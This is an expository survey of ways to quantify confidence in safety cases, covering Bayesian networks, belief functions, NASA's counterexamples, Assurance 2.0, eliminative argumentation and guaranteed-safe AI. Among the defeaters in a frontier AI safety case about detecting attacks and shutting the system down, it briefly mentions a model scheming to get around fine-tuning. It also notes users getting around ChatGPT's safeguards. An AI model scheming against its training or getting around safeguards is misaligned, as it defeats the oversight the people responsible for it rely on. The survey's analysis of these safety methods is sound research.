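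A Bayesian network can represent dependence directly. The assessor draws arrows between claims that affect each other, and states how likely each claim is for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. If one engineer wrote both the specification and the model, the assessor might be only 50% confident in the model if the specification were wrong. If overall confidence in the model stays at 97%, the probability that all three subclaims are true rises to 95.9%, because the errors tend to occur together.

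Other methods use belief functions from the Dempster-Shafer theory described for self-driving cars. The assessor divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, for example 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a rule carries all three values up the argument tree. This separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

### Twelve proposals and nine counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) assessed twelve proposals from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway searched databases and followed references to find as many proposals as they could. They did not try to assemble a representative sample, so their count of failures cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of such methods in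 general.

Many of the proposers had applied their method to one small example and obtained a plausible figure, which is little evidence that the method works for other arguments. Since one clear failure would show that users cannot always trust a method, Graydon and Holloway reproduced each example where they could and looked for a variant that gave an implausible result. They kept the proposers' rules and weights as far as possible, so that nobody could easily blame the result on misuse.

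They found counterexamples for nine methods. They could not test the other three, because two of the papers contained no worked example that they could reproduce and the example in the third was unsuitable for the purpose.

In six methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for another. In three, the result depended on how engineers had chosen to divide up the hazards. Both problems affected a belief-function method by Ayoub and colleagues and the weighted averages proposed by Yamamoto, who rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A belief-function method by Zeng and colleagues had the first problem:

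| Method | Change to the example | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Evidence about one of 21 hazards becomes very poor | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Engineers then count 19 of the other hazards as one | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Yamamoto | One of ten hazards is probably not under control | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Yamamoto | Engineers then count the other nine hazards as one | 1.85 | 1.25 |
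| Zeng and colleagues | Confidence that the system meets one of four requirements drops from very high to very low | 98.8% of belief on "very high" | 97.3% of belief on "very high" |

Under Yamamoto's rule, nine hazards rated 2 and one rated −1 average 1.7. Averaging this with the argument's second branch, which is rated 2, gives 1.85. If the engineers describe the nine hazards as one hazard rated 2, the first average falls to 0.5 and the final figure to 1.25, even though the machine and the evidence are the same.

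Some failures were specific to one method. The method of Nair and colleagues rates a list of hazards partly on whether different people wrote and checked it, and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn top marks, because the record counts as information about their competence. The network used in another project, SERENE, represents how often a system fails and how severe its failures are as separate quantities, so it cannot distinguish a system whose frequent failures are trivial from one whose frequent failures are catastrophic.

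### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng illustrated their Bayesian network with a short argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. They assumed 90% confidence that the engineers had done so, and 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. The network gave 89.46% confidence that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When it was 99.9%, the calculated confidence in safety was 89.996%. When it was 0.1%, meaning the assessor was almost sure that the engineers had missed a hazard, the calculated confidence in safety was still 86.404%.

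The cause is one small table in the network, which sets the probability that the premises are adequate. If the list is complete, this probability is 1. If the list is incomplete but engineers could have obtained the missing information, it is 0.8. If they could not have obtained it, the probability is 1 again, although a hazard that nobody could have discovered is still dangerous. The result is therefore:

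Confidence in safety = 0.9 × [1 − 0.2 × P(list incomplete) × P(missing information obtainable)]

Even if both probabilities in the brackets are 1, confidence cannot fall below 72%. The published results correspond to a 20% chance that the missing information was obtainable, but NASA's list of inputs gives 85%. With 85%, confidence in the pessimistic case would be about 75%. This is a larger fall, but confidence is still surprisingly high for someone who completely distrusts the hazard list.

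Zhao and his co-authors called the numbers in this table "very arbitrary" and said that, in practice, experts should discuss them. Better numbers might have fixed the example, but an assessor would need a similar table for every step in the argument, and a bad table can produce a final figure that looks reasonable, as 89.46% does.

The counterexample is less decisive than it seems in one respect. An assessor could be 86% confident that a system is safe without trusting its hazard analysis at all, if most systems of that kind are safe. But that confidence would come almost entirely from the record of other systems rather than from the safety case.

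### A wrong specification and a valid proof

Denney, Pai and Habli built a network with the same structure as the safety argument. It calculates confidence in each claim as a weighted average of confidence in the claims below it. In one part of their example, confidence in "computation correct" is the average of confidence in "specification correct" and confidence in "proof correct".

As with the gas valve, a specification can be wrong although the proof is valid. These are the results of averaging with equal weights, compared with the range of probabilities that both claims can have together:

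| Confidence in the specification | Confidence in the proof | Average | Probability that both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% to 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 49% to 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 0% to 1% |

The average looks right when both claims are well supported, but it is misleading when the assessor discovers a serious problem, which is when the figure matters most. An assessor who gave the proof 80% of the weight would be about 79% confident in a program even if its specification were almost certainly wrong. Further work on the proof could raise the figure slightly without making the tank any safer.

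Averaging confidence works when each subclaim covers a separate share of the risk. If half the demands on a system come in winter and half in summer, confidence that it will handle the next demand is the average of the confidence for winter and the confidence for summer. A specification and a proof do not divide the risk this way, because every demand relies on both.

### Thirty-one students and twenty-one experts

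Two of the twelve methods came with evidence from people as well as worked examples. Cyra and Górski tested their belief-function method on 31 master's students in three groups. The students judged how strongly a conclusion followed from its premises on a five-point scale of phrases such as "with very high confidence". When they judged the same case twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Their answers differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 points.

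The method's answers therefore agreed with the students' about as well as the students agreed with themselves. This is encouraging if the aim is to imitate human judgement, but the fit is good partly because the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's conversion between phrases and numbers. The experiment also cannot show whether the conclusions were true, and people may misjudge such arguments in similar ways.

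Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had no record of the method's accuracy to consult, and they may have wanted to please the presenters. The survey measures whether the method appeals to experts, which affects whether they would use it.

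Graydon and Holloway also doubt that some of the methods could be used on a full safety case. Zhao's network needs nine input probabilities for each step of reasoning, so an argument with a thousand steps would need 9,000, most of which have no reliable source. Few of the proposers say what an assessor should do with the result, so a reader who sees 80% confidence cannot tell whether it is enough to justify putting the system into service.

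They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Passing the first test is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that always reports medium confidence would pass it. The last test is the most informative but the hardest, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

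One could object that verbal assessment has not passed these tests either. Graydon and Holloway answer that when the quality of both is unknown, a number is riskier than a verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust numbers more. This claim about readers is plausible, but it also needs evidence. Their firmer conclusion is that proposers must show that a method works before anyone relies on it to approve a dangerous system.

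### Logic first and arithmetic afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby answered the NASA study in December 2025 with a new method, part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to building safety cases. They think most of the counterexamples arise because the older methods use a single calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In their approach, assessors first look for defeaters and check that each claim follows from those below it. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes.

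This order resolves the worst cases. An assessor who is 99% confident in a valve's proof and 1% confident in its specification would reject the argument at the first stage, before any averaging. The assessor would also reject an argument in which 20 hazards are under control and one is not.

The assessor then chooses a rule for each step according to how its subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step with three subclaims, in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

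| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the success of the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
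| Each removes doubts that the others also remove | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim in an independent way | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

With the product of doubts, adding subclaims raises confidence, whereas it usually lowers it. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods miss errors independently, the chance that both have missed one is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

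Each step can also have a side condition, which must be true for the reasoning to work. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence in this condition. In the hazard-list example, the side condition is that the list is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, confidence in safety is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. With 99.9%, it is 89.9%. With 0.1%, the argument would fail the logical check, and the calculation would give only 0.09% anyway.

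Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the complaint about dividing up hazards. If a system has two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence, the plain average is 72.5%. If engineers split the first into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They consider this contrived, because an argument usually has natural divisions and less evidence for each part would justify less confidence in it. Their own weighted average gives a more convincing answer. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts cover a twentieth each, and the result stays at 72.5%.

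### What the reply leaves open

The method sensibly gives a lower figure when confidence in the hazard list is lower, but many other formulas would do the same, so this does not show that 76.5% and 89.9% are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby's derivations and worked examples show that their rules follow from the laws of probability if certain conditions are met. They do not show that assessors can tell whether those conditions are met or supply reliable numbers.

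In the comparison above, the choice of rule changes the remaining doubt by a factor of 150, from 0.3% to 45%, for the same three levels of confidence. An assessor who wrongly treats two kinds of evidence as independent may therefore make a larger error than one who misjudges the evidence itself. Engineers faced the same problem with the two-channel systems that Littlewood and Rushby studied.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for such a mistake through the side condition, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the assessor is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are independent, their rule reduces 99.5% to about 89.6%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the extra evidence appears to have lowered confidence. This happens because the rule gives no credit when the side condition is false. Even if static analysis added nothing in that case, testing would still provide 95%,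 and the overall figure would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

The hazard-list result is also a lower limit, because it is the probability that the argument holds, and a system may be safe even if the argument for it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this in their conclusion, where they use the same formula as for the valve. An assessor who thinks the system has a 60% chance of being safe if the argument fails should raise 76.5% to about 91%. But that 60% is a further judgement for which the safety case contains no evidence.

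The reply to NASA relies mainly on the check for logical soundness, which requires assessors to decide when a claim is credible enough to count as true. Confidence of 1% is obviously too low, but 70% or 80% might pass in a less critical system. If 19 hazards at 99% and one at 70% carry equal shares of the risk, the average confidence is still 97.6%. A manager who saw only that top figure would miss the weak claim, though an assessor who looked through the whole tree would notice it.

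One of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples has this weakness. They average 99% confidence in a specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the oracle that judged the tests, and get 96% for the claim that the software is correct. As in Denney's example, the claim depends on the specification being right, whatever the tests show. If confidence in the specification were 80%, the average would still be about 90%.

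Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores how these subclaims depend on each other, and then build a Bayesian network for the same argument. In the network, a wrong specification also makes the oracle likely to be wrong, so the tests may approve a faulty program. With their invented inputs, an incorrect program passes its tests about 33% of the time. This falls to about 13% if the engineers test only after judging that the specification is suitable for testing. They say that the relationships matter more than the values, which they "plucked from the air". The network is useful because it shows a weakness in the oracle that an average would hide.

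### Seven components of an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 on an AI safety case, starting from a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Nobody can test for attacks that have not yet been invented, so the template relies partly on watching for new ones after release.

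The researchers examined one fragment of the case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the developer would shut the system down within one more. The calculation has seven components: the strength of the evidence for each of the three stages, a side condition for each item of evidence, and a final condition that the stages follow one another without delay. One side condition is that a shutdown drill represents what managers would do in a real emergency.

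For illustration, they assumed confidence of 60% to 90% in the components. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives no confidence in the seven-day claim. The product rule gives about 17%.

They then calculated what an overall confidence of 95% would require if all seven components were equally strong:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

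Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Larger arguments need more confidence in each component, because all the components share 5% of doubt. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach where a component depends on a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. They add that 95% confidence overall could easily be too low for a dangerous system.

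Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both, confidence can only fall on the way up the tree, so a long argument always ends with a low figure. The rules also take little account of the argument's structure. If a team breaks one vague step into ten careful ones and has 99% confidence in each, its overall confidence comes out at about 90%. Barrett and colleagues had noticed the same penalty for thoroughness.

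The new method still gives a low figure for this particular argument. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it, they concluded that each stage builds on the one before, so multiplying is the right rule here. They left out the final condition about delays and got about 22%. The figure is low because of the assumed inputs and because the argument requires every stage to succeed.

Even so, 22% is the probability of meeting all three separate deadlines, which is not quite the probability that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. If monitoring took two days and the update took three, a shutdown on the sixth day would still be in time. An argument about the total delay could support more confidence from the same evidence. Barrett and colleagues mention that a second, independent line of defence could also improve on their result.

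### Language models as the panel of experts

To assign numbers to the evidence, Barrett and colleagues considered the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel answered in up to five rounds and stopped early if its estimates were close together. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed little between rounds.

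The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the trial. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated and less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters. The researchers describe the result as preliminary, and calibration alone is a weak test. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events would happen.

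The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case was justified. Its estimate was 19% for the concern that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% for each of the other seven, even though these included defeaters as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators. Across ten runs, the panel's estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

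Repeatability is an advantage over asking a few people in private, because outsiders can more easily check how someone obtained a number. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 50 independent experts. A newer model might forecast better, but its copies would still share its errors. The researchers compared estimates for the Metaculus questions with known outcomes, but nobody can do this for the defeaters.

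Barrett and colleagues also use numbers more modestly, to decide which doubt to investigate first. One doubt is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. With the assumed figures, disproving the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while disproving the second would raise it only to 20%. The first doubt also seems more likely to be justified and easier to investigate.

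It therefore comes first on all three counts, however they are weighted. Under the product rule, confidence in the other five components doesn't affect which investigation would help more, because it multiplies both results equally. A decision to release the system is much more sensitive to the confidence values. If confidence in each of the seven components were 98% instead of 99.3%, a difference that few assessors could justify, overall confidence would fall from 95% to 87%.

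## Eliminative argumentation as an alternative to probabilities

Some engineers prefer not to express their confidence in a claim as a probability. In eliminative argumentation, they list every reason they can think of to doubt the claim, then try to remove the reasons one at a time. Goodenough and colleagues, who developed the method at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, measure confidence by counting how many doubts engineers have listed and how many they have removed.

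Supporters of eliminative argumentation want to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

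### Doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference

Goodenough and colleagues explain the kinds of defeater with an argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as Harry having renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as Harry really having been born in London. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, birth there would not have made him British. Harry may still be British in the last two cases, but this argument no longer shows it.

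Suppose the engineers of the gas valve have corrected their specification, which now requires the valve to be shut above 8 bar. They claim that it captures the safety requirement, which is that gas pressure must never burst the tank. Their evidence is the tank's certificate and a report by reviewers who compared the specification with the certificate and found no discrepancy. The engineers list seven doubts:

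| Target | Reason for doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The specification may not cover a broken sensor | Removed: it requires the valve to shut |
| Claim | Gas already in the pipe may raise the pressure after the valve shuts | Removed: the rise is too small to matter |
| Claim | The tank may burst below 8 bar in very cold weather | Not removed |
| Evidence | The reviewers may have read an old version | Removed: the version numbers match |
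| Evidence | The certificate may belong to another tank | Removed: the serial numbers match |
| Inference | The reviewers may have misread the notation | Removed: they correctly predicted what it requires in 20 test situations |
| Inference | The reviewers may share the authors' misunderstandings | Removed: a second firm repeated the review |

Goodenough and colleagues would write the engineers' confidence as 6|7, read as "six out of seven". Before the engineers compared the serial numbers, they would have written 5|7.

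When engineers cannot remove a doubt, they have to change either the system or the claim. Here they could install a heater. If the certificate is valid down to −10 °C, they could instead claim only that the specification is correct above that temperature. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but someone must make sure nobody uses the tank in colder weather.

### Why five out of seven is not 5/7

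A score of 5|7 means only that the engineers have removed five of the seven doubts they listed about the specification. It is not a probability of 5/7, which would mean a 29% chance that the specification is wrong. Before the engineers had removed any doubts, the score was 0|7, but this did not mean that the specification was certain to be wrong. The score also cannot be simplified like a fraction, because 10|14 leaves four doubts and 5|7 leaves two.

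Goodenough and colleagues compare the two measures on a program with four sections, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that appears whenever that section runs. Before any test, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or 99.6%. One successful test that runs three sections raises this probability to 99.9% and the score from 0|4 to 3|4. They prefer the score because it shows why the test should increase confidence. But the probability of an error also falls by three-quarters, from 0.4% to 0.1%. The measures agree because an error is equally likely in each section. Only the probability shows that the program was very likely free of such errors before the test.

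Once a doubt has been removed, further evidence against it also does not raise the score. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt about reliability, another 15,000 add nothing, although they would halve the failure probability that the tests support. Engineers can get credit for the extra tests by making a stronger claim, since Goodenough and colleagues allow claims that contain a probability, such as "The system is safe with 99.99% probability". The method therefore keeps failure probabilities for a plant and replaces only the probability that the argument for them is right.

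### Cohen's ranks and Graydon's objection

Goodenough and colleagues call their score a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised scientists for supporting a general rule just by collecting examples of it. He thought a rule gained support by holding in many different circumstances, and that one counterexample could refute it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this idea, known as eliminative induction, into a system of grades.

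*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains the system with one of Cohen's examples. To test whether bees can tell colours apart, Karl von Frisch checked whether they returned to sugar placed on blue card. He then varied the shape, smell and other features of the food source, in case the bees were relying on those. In Cohen's system, scientists begin with the factor most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Each later test varies one more factor together with all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third of five tests but not the fourth has grade 3|5, however often scientists repeat the third test.

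These grades are ranks, like finishing positions in a race. On the same series of tests, a hypothesis with grade 4 has more support than one with grade 3, but the grades do not show how much more, so adding or dividing them makes no sense. Cohen rejected simply counting the tests a hypothesis had passed, partly because some factors matter more than others. For a hypothesis about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating may matter more than the temperature.

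Goodenough and colleagues do not rank the doubts about a claim. They count how many have been eliminated out of the total, and add these counts across claims. If the claim about the specification scores 6|7 and a separate claim about the proof scores 2|3, the two together score 8|10, before counting any doubts about the step that combines them. Graydon objects that this treats a rank as a quantity. Without Cohen's ordering, an argument with a higher score may have weaker support. He accepts that the count might still be useful, but says nobody has shown this, and recommends giving it another name.

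He also describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert the counts into a probability distribution. For a score of 5|7, the distribution's average is 5/7. This treats the doubts like seven tosses of the same coin and restores the reading that Goodenough and colleagues rejected.

### Unequal doubts and missing ones

Graydon gives an example of two doubts about a software test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Removing either doubt gives a score of 1|2, although a mix-up over versions is far more likely. The valve's score has the same weakness. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 5% chance that cold weather made the specification wrong, and a 0.1% chance of a mistake from each of the other six causes. Removing those six doubts raises the score from 0|7 to 6|7, but reduces the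 total doubt only from about 5.6% to 5%.

In 2012 Goodenough and colleagues accepted that the count should reflect how likely or important each doubt is. In a later paper, which Graydon quotes, they called this "not essential" because developers would not list trivial doubts to improve their score. Graydon answers that honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. His example, from Goodenough and colleagues' own work, is the program with four sections, which has only two possible routes through it. If engineers list one doubt for each route instead of each section, the same successful test scores 1|2 instead of 3|4. Splitting up hazards caused similar problems for some of the numerical methods NASA examined.

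In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein agree that scores from different arguments are not comparable. They call the total "not so interesting" and say that engineers should concentrate on the doubts that remain. This advice helps the valve's engineers, who can see that they need to investigate cold weather. It does not help a regulator decide whether a system with one remaining doubt is safer than one with three, because the number of remaining doubts also ignores their importance.

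The list may also be incomplete. Goodenough and colleagues reply that hazard lists have the same problem, and that engineers always decide at some point that they have considered enough. Their method makes this decision visible so that others can challenge it. Diemert and colleagues (2023) also call for an argument that the list is nearly complete, based for example on the searchers' experience and their use of a systematic method. Any remaining doubt should be reported to the people responsible for the system as a risk.

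This reply does not show how much doubt remains, and estimating that requires numbers again. Suppose two teams search separately for doubts. One finds seven and the other six, with five in common, making eight in all. If the teams work independently and every doubt is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4, so they have probably missed very little. But the estimate would not account for a danger that no engineer has yet thought of, because both teams would miss it.

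### Assurance 2.0 and the standard of indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 also relies on defeaters, but gives no partial credit for removing most of them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that marks a claim as "unsupported" while any defeater against it is unresolved, along with every claim that depends on that claim. The doubt about cold weather would therefore keep the valve's safety case open, even though the engineers have removed the other six. To close the case, they must refute the doubt, change the case, or justify accepting the doubt as an insignificant risk.

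When engineers refute a defeater (a doubt about a claim) in Assurance 2.0, the claim returns to the status it had before anyone raised the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues instead hold that refuting a defeater raises confidence in the claim. Their view seems more realistic, since engineers who have looked for a problem and found none know more than engineers who never looked. But how much confidence should rise depends on how likely the search was to find the problem if there was one, which the count of refuted defeaters does not show.

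Assurance 2.0 requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that assessors are so sure of it that "no credible new information would change" their judgement. If this standard is taken literally, nobody can know that a case meets it, because that depends on information nobody has yet. Assessors can know only that they searched thoroughly and found nothing that changed their judgement. Before radioactivity was discovered, a careful physicist might have considered Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age indefeasible.

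The word "credible" makes the standard easier to apply because assessors can ignore far-fetched possibilities, but they have to judge which ones those are. The standard is more useful as an instruction to keep searching until no plausible doubt remains than as a description of what the assessors have established.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such a judgement can be wrong, because it may depend on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect". They therefore also express their confidence in the judgement as a subjective probability, but do not use this probability to accept or reject a case. Checking it would again require a set of comparable cases.

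### Twenty missed problems at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system certified for use in cars and industrial equipment. According to *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), the company prepared six safety cases for the system between 2010 and 2016. Each contained a conventional argument for outside auditors and a Bayesian network for the company's own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. In 2018 the company replaced the network with eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. It fixed some immediately. For those that needed more time, it sent the certification body 13 formal requests, each with a plan for correcting the problem.

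One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. Safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed the rule and were told that they did, and a random audit supported this. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an exception. Some programmers said that colleagues did not always publish new results after reviewers sent the code back for changes. This had worried them for some time but had not seemed serious enough to report.

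Hobbs works for the company and describes only one product. The company did not prepare both a Bayesian network and an eliminative argument for the same version, so the two cannot be compared directly. The improvement may have come from asking for exceptions, which engineers could also do before building a Bayesian network. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, although six rounds of certification had not. His account is therefore better evidence for asking people what might be wrong than for abandoning numbers. The company was still considering adding numerical weights to see which evidence mattered most.

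### Confidence in words

In their 2023 paper, Diemert and colleagues describe confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high. They use words because engineers usually rely on experience and accepted practice to judge the combined strength of evidence. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting program contains a defect. Code inspection and successful tests together justify moderate confidence that it does not. A formal proof would increase this confidence but is not yet available. The engineers write these rules in the safety case, so they can also use it to see what evidence to obtain next.

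The rules are easy to read and challenge, but confidence levels expressed in words are hard to combine. If a claim needs two subclaims and each has moderate confidence, it is unclear whether the claim deserves moderate or low confidence. Diemert and colleagues say that research on this is continuing. Two assessors may also agree on "high" when one means 95% and the other 99.9%. For the valve, the system could be refused at 95% and accepted at 99.9%.

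### What nineteen practitioners said

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in this work. All 19 had used review by colleagues, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that calculate confidence, and only one had a clearly positive opinion.

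Some critics doubted that the methods worked, or that experts could turn what they knew into reliable inputs. Others feared that people would trust a number with no real basis. One participant did not want to defend 86% confidence in a system's safety to a regulator. Many also found the results hard to interpret.

These opinions come mostly from people with little practical experience of the methods. Only two participants had used one on a real system, and one was positive while the other's opinion was unclear. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about the methods but had not used them on a real system. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks, and Diemert has helped to develop eliminative argumentation, so people who use defeaters may be overrepresented.

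Participants who had used defeaters generally found them valuable, but said there was no clear rule for when to stop looking for more. Some worried that leaving resolved doubts in a finished case would invite criticism from readers who did not know the method. Engineers can also reword an ordinary claim as a doubt and then resolve it, which may make confidence seem higher than it should be. Nine participants raised the problem of subjectivity. Diemert and colleagues say this problem affects both verbal and numerical assessments, because practitioners with different experience weigh the same evidence differently. Only six of the 19 participants said they had used any confidence assessment to help decide whether to put a system into service.

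## Guaranteed-safe AI and the probability that the world model is wrong

Most of the safety practitioners in the interviews distrusted calculated confidence, but some AI researchers want developers of powerful systems to give a number for safety and back it with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof could cover inputs that nobody tried, but a proof about an AI system's effects on people needs a mathematical description of the world they live in.

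### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state and action. A safety specification assigns the AI system's behaviour under that model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is harmed. A verifier calculates this number or a bound on it. The system counts as "guaranteed safe" if the result is within a permitted range. Nobody has to understand the system's internal workings, because the verifier checks only its behaviour.

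Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
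| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules that use learned versions of some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
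| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

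*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong. A high grade for one component does not make up for a low grade for another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would give a sound bound only on what happens inside a simulator that nobody understands.

### What a bound of one in a million depends on

Suppose an AI system fills the gas tank every night, and a verifier certifies that the probability of harm is below 10⁻⁶ per filling under model m. In symbols, the certificate states:

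P(harm | AI system, m) < 10⁻⁶

This is a claim about the model. It applies to the real tank only if the tank and its surroundings behave as m describes, the engineers entered the right starting conditions, the certified AI system is the one in use, and the specification defines harm correctly. The certificate gives no probability for any of these conditions. As with the valve program, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong could raise the overall figure to about 10⁻⁴.

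Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the calculation should include doubt about the model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps under the model, then:

P(the system meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

An AI system that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps a day. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the guaranteed probability of a day without a violation is 42%. To reach 99.9%, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁹.

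They do not explain how to measure ε. One could compare the model's predictions with what happens. By the rule used earlier for specifications, n correct predictions and no wrong ones support an error rate of at most 3/n at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing one day of operation at 99.9% would therefore take about 3,000 days of correct predictions, or just over eight years, under the same conditions. Such measurements are scarce. A successful proof check cannot replace them, because it can miss errors, as it did in the Algebraic World Model experiments.

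Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for one hour is 96.5%. Over 24 consecutive hours, it falls back to 42% unless the repeated checks use new information that can reveal errors in the model.

### Checking every model in a set

Engineers who cannot choose one model can give the verifier several. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to contain a credal set, the kind of set described for self-driving cars. The verifier then reports the worst result:

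Bound = the highest P(harm | AI system, m) for any model m in the set

If the true model is in the set, the real probability of harm cannot exceed this bound. If the set instead contains a model whose probability for every event is within d of the true probability, the real probability of harm is at most the bound plus d. For a bound of 10⁻⁶ to remain useful, d must be around 10⁻⁶ or smaller.

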